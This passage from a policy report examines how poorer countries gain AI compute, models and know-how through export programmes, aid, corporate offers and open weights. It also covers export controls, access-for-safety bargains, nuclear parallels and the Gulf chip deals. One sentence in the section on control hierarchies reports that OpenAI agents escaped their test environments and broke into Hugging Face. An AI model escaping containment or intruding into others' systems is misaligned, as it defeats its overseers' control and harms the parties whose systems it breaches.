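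The programme's defenders can point to Africa, where American diplomacy seems to have brought some business that would otherwise have gone to Chinese firms. *US companies win billions in African data center deals* (Tilsley, 2026) reported contracts from Lesotho to Gabon for AI data centres and electricity. Lesotho is a least developed country, so the deals may reach places that investors had ignored, if the companies build what they have announced. However, the department's rules favour proposals for markets where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology, so a poor country has a weaker claim to help if China isn't competing there.

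### Aid programmes

Aid agencies have much less money, but they spend a larger share of it on the skills and data that the poorest countries lack. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Sweden's aid agency started Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D) in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars. The programme paid for research by Africans and for university laboratories, including one in Dodoma, Tanzania, and one in Burkina Faso. In November 2023 Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced a larger collaboration, worth £80 million, to create or expand at least eight African university laboratories and help at least ten countries write rules for AI.

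Since 2019, Germany's development agency, GIZ, has run FAIR Forward, which works with seven African and Asian countries. In Rwanda it supported the start-up Digital Umuganda and the Mozilla Foundation in collecting more than 2,000 hours of recorded speech in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Anyone may download the recordings. If GIZ left, they would remain, and so would a Rwandan firm that knows how to make more. This is a modest form of technology transfer, and it needed hardly any AI chips. It is harder to establish how many people use the results, since donors tend to count data sets, laboratories and policies.

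These programmes depend on shrinking budgets. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and Germany has also cut its development budget. In June 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected that total aid would fall by 9% to 17% that year. AI projects may fare better than others because ministers like them, but they would compete with vaccines and food for a smaller sum.

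### What companies sell and give away

Sales of "sovereign AI" are far larger than any aid programme. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it expected more than $20 billion from these sales in that financial year, at least six times what Guterres wants for the UN's fund. Most of the revenue comes from governments and companies in rich countries.

In May 2025 OpenAI began OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local languages. It also asked partner countries to invest in the company's wider Stargate data-centre project, which a least developed country could not afford to do. Early partners included the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Britain. Argentina joined in October 2025, with a letter of intent for a project worth up to $25 billion.

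Poorer countries more often get donated access. In February 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with Rwanda's government covering health, education and public administration. The agreement includes 2,000 subscriptions for teachers, credits for government developers, and training. OpenAI offered users in India a free year of one of its paid subscriptions from November 2025. If either company stopped providing access, users would keep what they had learned but could no longer use its models.

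Google offers up to $350,000 of cloud credits to some AI start-ups, including those in its African accelerator. At $3 an hour per chip, that would rent 13 chips around the clock for a year, enough for a small team to adapt a model and test a product. Suppliers can afford this because spare capacity costs them less than the list price and some recipients become paying customers.

Critics think the credits are meant to attract customers who will then find it hard to leave. France's competition authority warned in 2023 that cloud credits, together with the fees companies charge for moving data out, could lock customers in. A team that uses standard software can move to another cloud when the credits end, but one that relies on a provider's own tools may have to rewrite much of its work. Donors could address this by paying for credits that recipients can spend with any provider. India partly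 does this by subsidising chips from several companies.

### Open-weight models

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, it works without an internet connection, and the developer can't switch it off or raise its price. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so these models may be China's most important contribution to AI abroad. However, the companies release them for commercial reasons, and Xi's list of pledges did not mention them.

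Developers in poorer countries have made good use of open-weight models. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, adapted Alibaba's Qwen models to 31 of the country's languages and released versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. In Kenya, Jacaranda Health adapted Meta's Llama to answer questions in Swahili from pregnant women and new mothers. Neither group could have afforded to train such a model from scratch. A package built on Sunbird's work would probably be ineligible for the American exports programme because the underlying model is Chinese.

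Broader figures are harder to interpret. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese company DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people elsewhere. But much of that use is through a free chatbot, which DeepSeek can withdraw, and Microsoft competes with DeepSeek.

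Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. A model with 14 billion parameters fits on one chip, but DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion and needs at least nine H100s just to hold it in memory. Those would cost about $450,000 at the $50,000 a chip assumed earlier. Downloads also usually leave out the training data and the full method, though DeepSeek's detailed papers on its methods pass on some know-how to readers with enough expertise to follow them.

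Some developers release the training data, the code and a detailed account of the method along with the weights, as Swiss universities did with Apertus in September 2025. This comes closest to full technology transfer, because another team could in principle repeat the work. The universities used up to 4,096 chips, however, as many as India allotted to Sarvam.

It is uncertain whether Chinese firms will keep releasing the weights of their best models. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed and sold access to it. Two other developers of open models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have investors who expect revenue. Meta, once the leading American supporter of open weights, has also become more cautious about releasing them. However, open releases win users abroad for companies that lack the chips to run the models for them. Xi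 also urged countries in July to "encourage open source", though his speech does not bind companies.

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. But its knowledge becomes dated and newer models outperform it, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier will still depend on someone else to publish the next one.

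## Does wider access endanger security, and can it be traded for safety commitments?

An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once released, which makes it valuable to a poor country but also worries security officials. They also worry that buyers can pass AI chips on to a country that Washington bars from having them, and that a large enough cluster can train a model that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends.

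Diversion is the security risk with the strongest evidence. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without breaking any rule. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

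Smugglers are suspected of moving chips to China through commercial hubs. Members of Congress are asking whether officials mishandled a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The poorest countries could add little to this smuggling. Even if smugglers stole all 60,000 chips that a $3 billion UN fund could buy, China's stock of smuggled chips would grow by about a tenth.

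### Which forms of help does the argument reach?

The risk depends on how much capability the help adds and whether the supplier can withdraw it.

| Form of help | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How far does the security case apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud time | Yes, almost at once | Little at small scale: the provider can close the account |
| Hundreds of local chips | No, though they age and need spare parts | Little: the main risk is resale |
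| Tens of thousands of local chips | No | Strongly: the owner could train a powerful model or resell in bulk |
| Weights of models already public | No | Hardly: anyone can download them |
| Weights of the best closed models | No | Very strongly: users could remove the safeguards and copy the model |
| Know-how for adapting models | No | Little: universities teach it openly |
| Know-how for making chips or training leading models | No | Strongly: the recipient could do without its suppliers |

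Small clusters pose some risk even if nobody trains a model on them. The 650 chips that a vulnerable country might get from the UN fund could hold about 70 copies of DeepSeek's V3, enough to help a team of hackers. But the same team could rent that many chips for about $2,000 an hour, so refusing the aid would not stop them. Cloud time has a different weakness, because a provider can close an account only if it knows who is behind it, and a shell company can hide the real customer.

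### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods abroad. The United States first applied them to AI chips for China in October 2022. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended these controls worldwide.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy freely. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost nothing. Every other country, from Switzerland to Malawi, had a national cap on purchases.

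BIS measured the caps in "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, gives the national cap as 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

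Two kinds of purchase did not count against the cap. Each buyer could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and a company that met strict security standards had a separate allowance that could grow to 320,000 chips.

The table compares these limits with what the UN fund could buy. The last column shows how long each cluster would need to perform 10^26 operations with its chips running at 40% of their top speed. The rule restricted the weights of closed models trained with more operations than that.

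| Amount of compute | H100s | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A country's share of a $1 billion fund (92 countries) | 220 | 36 years |
| A country's share of a $3 billion fund (92 countries) | 650 | 12 years |
| A country's share of a $3 billion fund (30 countries) | 2,000 | 4 years |
| Licence-free imports, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 5 years |
| National cap | 50,000 | 2 months |
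| National cap with government assurances | 100,000 | 1 month |
| One approved company by 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days |

Two universities together could have imported even the largest share without a licence. The caps mattered more to countries like India, whose public scheme alone listed 38,000 chips.

The threshold is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. DeepSeek reported training V3 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 650 chips could supply in six months. However, a country that repeated this training would get a model much like one it can already download. For this reason, the rule exempted open weights and let the threshold for closed weights rise as open models improved.

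The small-order exemption had one serious gap, because it excluded countries under arms embargoes, including some of the world's poorest, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Sudan and Somalia. A university in Kinshasa, for example, could not have used it to import even ten chips.

### What replaced it

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive", as quoted in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). That decision by Congress's audit office found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, though nobody was enforcing it. The Commerce Department drafted another global rule but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule* (2026).

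BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its national caps, on 19 November 2026 and put a narrower rule in force (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters need licences for countries on older US security lists, which include Egypt and Pakistan, and now also for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They generally don't need one for Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and most other African countries, unless the buyer's parent company is based in China or another embargoed country.

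The rule also covers rented computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance, about 760 H100s, to companies from embargoed countries. This applies mainly to Chinese firms, but a Congolese start-up falls into the same category. The limit appears to be a total for all such customers, so a data centre with many Chinese clients might turn the start-up away.

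### Do controls entrench a hierarchy?

Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that countries should oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI*. China has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Diffusion Rule gave other countries grounds to agree. The 18 allies it favoured were all rich, and none was in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Even the most trusted companies could place no more than a quarter of their AI compute in the rest of the world outside the United States and those allies, although almost nine-tenths of humanity lives there.

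Poland, Israel and Switzerland also had caps, so the division was not simply between rich and poor. The Hudson Institute's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* objected to restrictions on allies such as the Baltic states and reported criticism that the system was unenforceable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought a tier system was still the best option, but one that treated India, Israel and Poland better and used chips as leverage in deals with undecided countries.

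No low-income country was anywhere near 50,000 chips, which answers part of the objection to the caps. But a country that hopes to develop an AI industry will also care who sets its future limit and whether it has any say.

Recent US policy has weakened the security justification too. In January 2026 Washington opened the way for approved Chinese customers to buy H200s, which are more capable than H100s, in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Even with the policy's volume limits, customer checks and laboratory tests, a university in Kinshasa may reasonably ask why it is considered a greater risk than those customers. Some of 2026's most alarming incidents also began with a leading American developer, OpenAI, whose agents escaped their test environments in July and broke into Hugging Face.

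### Access in return for safety commitments

Some researchers would offer access in exchange for safety commitments. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead a coalition whose members regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and prevent outsiders from undercutting the rules. The shared benefits would give other states a reason to join and "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation" (quoted in *Sharing the AI Windfall*).

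*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. In a summary of the report for GovAI, a research centre, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Profit sharing is the easiest to reconcile with security, because money for schools or clinics does not spread dangerous capabilities. But it does little for technological self-determination, one of the main reasons people give for wanting benefit sharing.

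A supplier that trades access for safety commitments keeps leverage only over help it can withdraw, such as cloud time, but a recipient worried about dependence wants chips, weights and know-how that it can keep. *Sharing the AI Windfall* calls giving other states real control over advanced AI "power-sharing", and acknowledges that very generous, irrevocable benefits begin to resemble it.

It is also unclear what a poor country would offer in return. A state with no advanced AI developer gives up nothing by promising not to train a dangerous model. It could agree to inspections, keep records of its chips and refuse to host companies trying to escape regulation elsewhere. Those promises would be valuable from a country with 50,000 chips, but for a university cluster the security benefit might not justify the paperwork.

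Trading access for safety commitments is still a proposal. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) write in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that companies develop AI and governments regulate it within existing imbalances of power. A country with few alternatives may accept conditions it did not help write.

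### What nuclear history suggests

O'Keefe modelled the proposal on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned a similar idea into law. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept international inspections of their nuclear material, and suppliers may export such material and processing equipment to them only where those inspections apply. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. This commitment is much stronger than any in UN texts on AI.

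Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid has helped spread nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar conclusion about technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also carries out nuclear inspections.

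Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that these programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give countries more to lose from sanctions, because the programmes often depend on foreign suppliers.

The studies measured different things, so both sides may be partly right. Aid makes a country more able to build a bomb, but continued dependence on a supplier gives it a reason to hold back. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a leader who already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. The cases that went wrong often involved things that suppliers could not take back. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and Pakistan enriched uranium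 with centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from the Netherlands. For AI, this history suggests more caution about sharing advanced know-how and closed weights than about providing cloud time.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on verification. Inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear material, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. They would learn much less from counting chips, because people can use the same chip to translate a textbook or plan a cyberattack, and a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything.

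Inspectors could at least check where the chips are. The Diffusion Rule called for some data-centre owners to explain how they would do this, and suggested timing the chips' replies to a nearby secure server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that chips had been moved from Nairobi to Shenzhen, but not how chips still in Nairobi were being used.

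Another difference is that governments controlled most nuclear technology when they negotiated the treaty, whereas a government that signed an AI version of Article IV would have to buy the technology from companies or compel them to share it.

Many developing countries also remember that the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All five still have nuclear weapons. India never signed the treaty, which it calls discriminatory.

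### The Gulf deals

The closest thing to a working bargain is in the Persian Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment and cut its ties with China.

The terms grew more ambitious after Trump visited the region in May 2025. The two governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Under a preliminary deal, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

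Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. A GB300 scores more than twice as high as an H100 on the BIS measure, so either approval alone exceeded the national cap in Biden's rule. Humain's chief executive had also promised that the company would not buy from Huawei.

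Deliveries are harder to trace than approvals. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had already installed the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE and had licences for another 60,400. The conditions were easier to enforce because Microsoft, an American company, owned and ran those machines. Washington's main sanction against G42 and Humain is to refuse the next licence, which is a real threat to companies planning years of expansion but does not recover chips already delivered.

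The published conditions deal mostly with China, physical security and investment, and do not appear to require safety tests of models trained on the chips. The Gulf deals therefore show that access can secure cooperation against chip diversion, but they are poor evidence that it can secure commitments on AI safety. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, supported continued partnership with both countries, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute.

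Few poorer countries could negotiate like this. The UAE has cheap energy and can pay in advance, and in March 2025 it pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It could also turn to China. Congo has cobalt but lacks the power supply and the capital. Some poor countries may instead get compute through the UAE, which in November 2025 announced a $1 billion programme for AI projects in Africa. They would depend on Emirati priorities as well as American licences.

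### Who may use restricted models?

Security restrictions now also apply to finished models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic offered its strongest public model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations working in those fields must apply to use Mythos.

Refusing access can weaken cybersecurity. A hospital in Dhaka runs much of the same software as one in Boston, and attackers can search it for flaws with whatever models they have. If defenders in rich countries use a restricted model to find flaws in widely used software, everyone who installs the fixes benefits. But nobody abroad is likely to check Bangladesh's own tax or health systems, so its defenders need either the model or help from someone who has it.

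National computer emergency teams, which many developing countries already have, are the obvious applicants. They need no chips or weights, and the developer can monitor their use and cut off their access. Deciding which teams to trust is hard, because some governments' cyber agencies attack as well as defend, and a team could pass what it finds to colleagues who spy on journalists. Leaving that decision to a company in San Francisco would revive the complaint about hierarchy. Regional teams that check software for several countries could mean fewer applicants to vet, though each government would have to let its neighbours' experts examine its systems.
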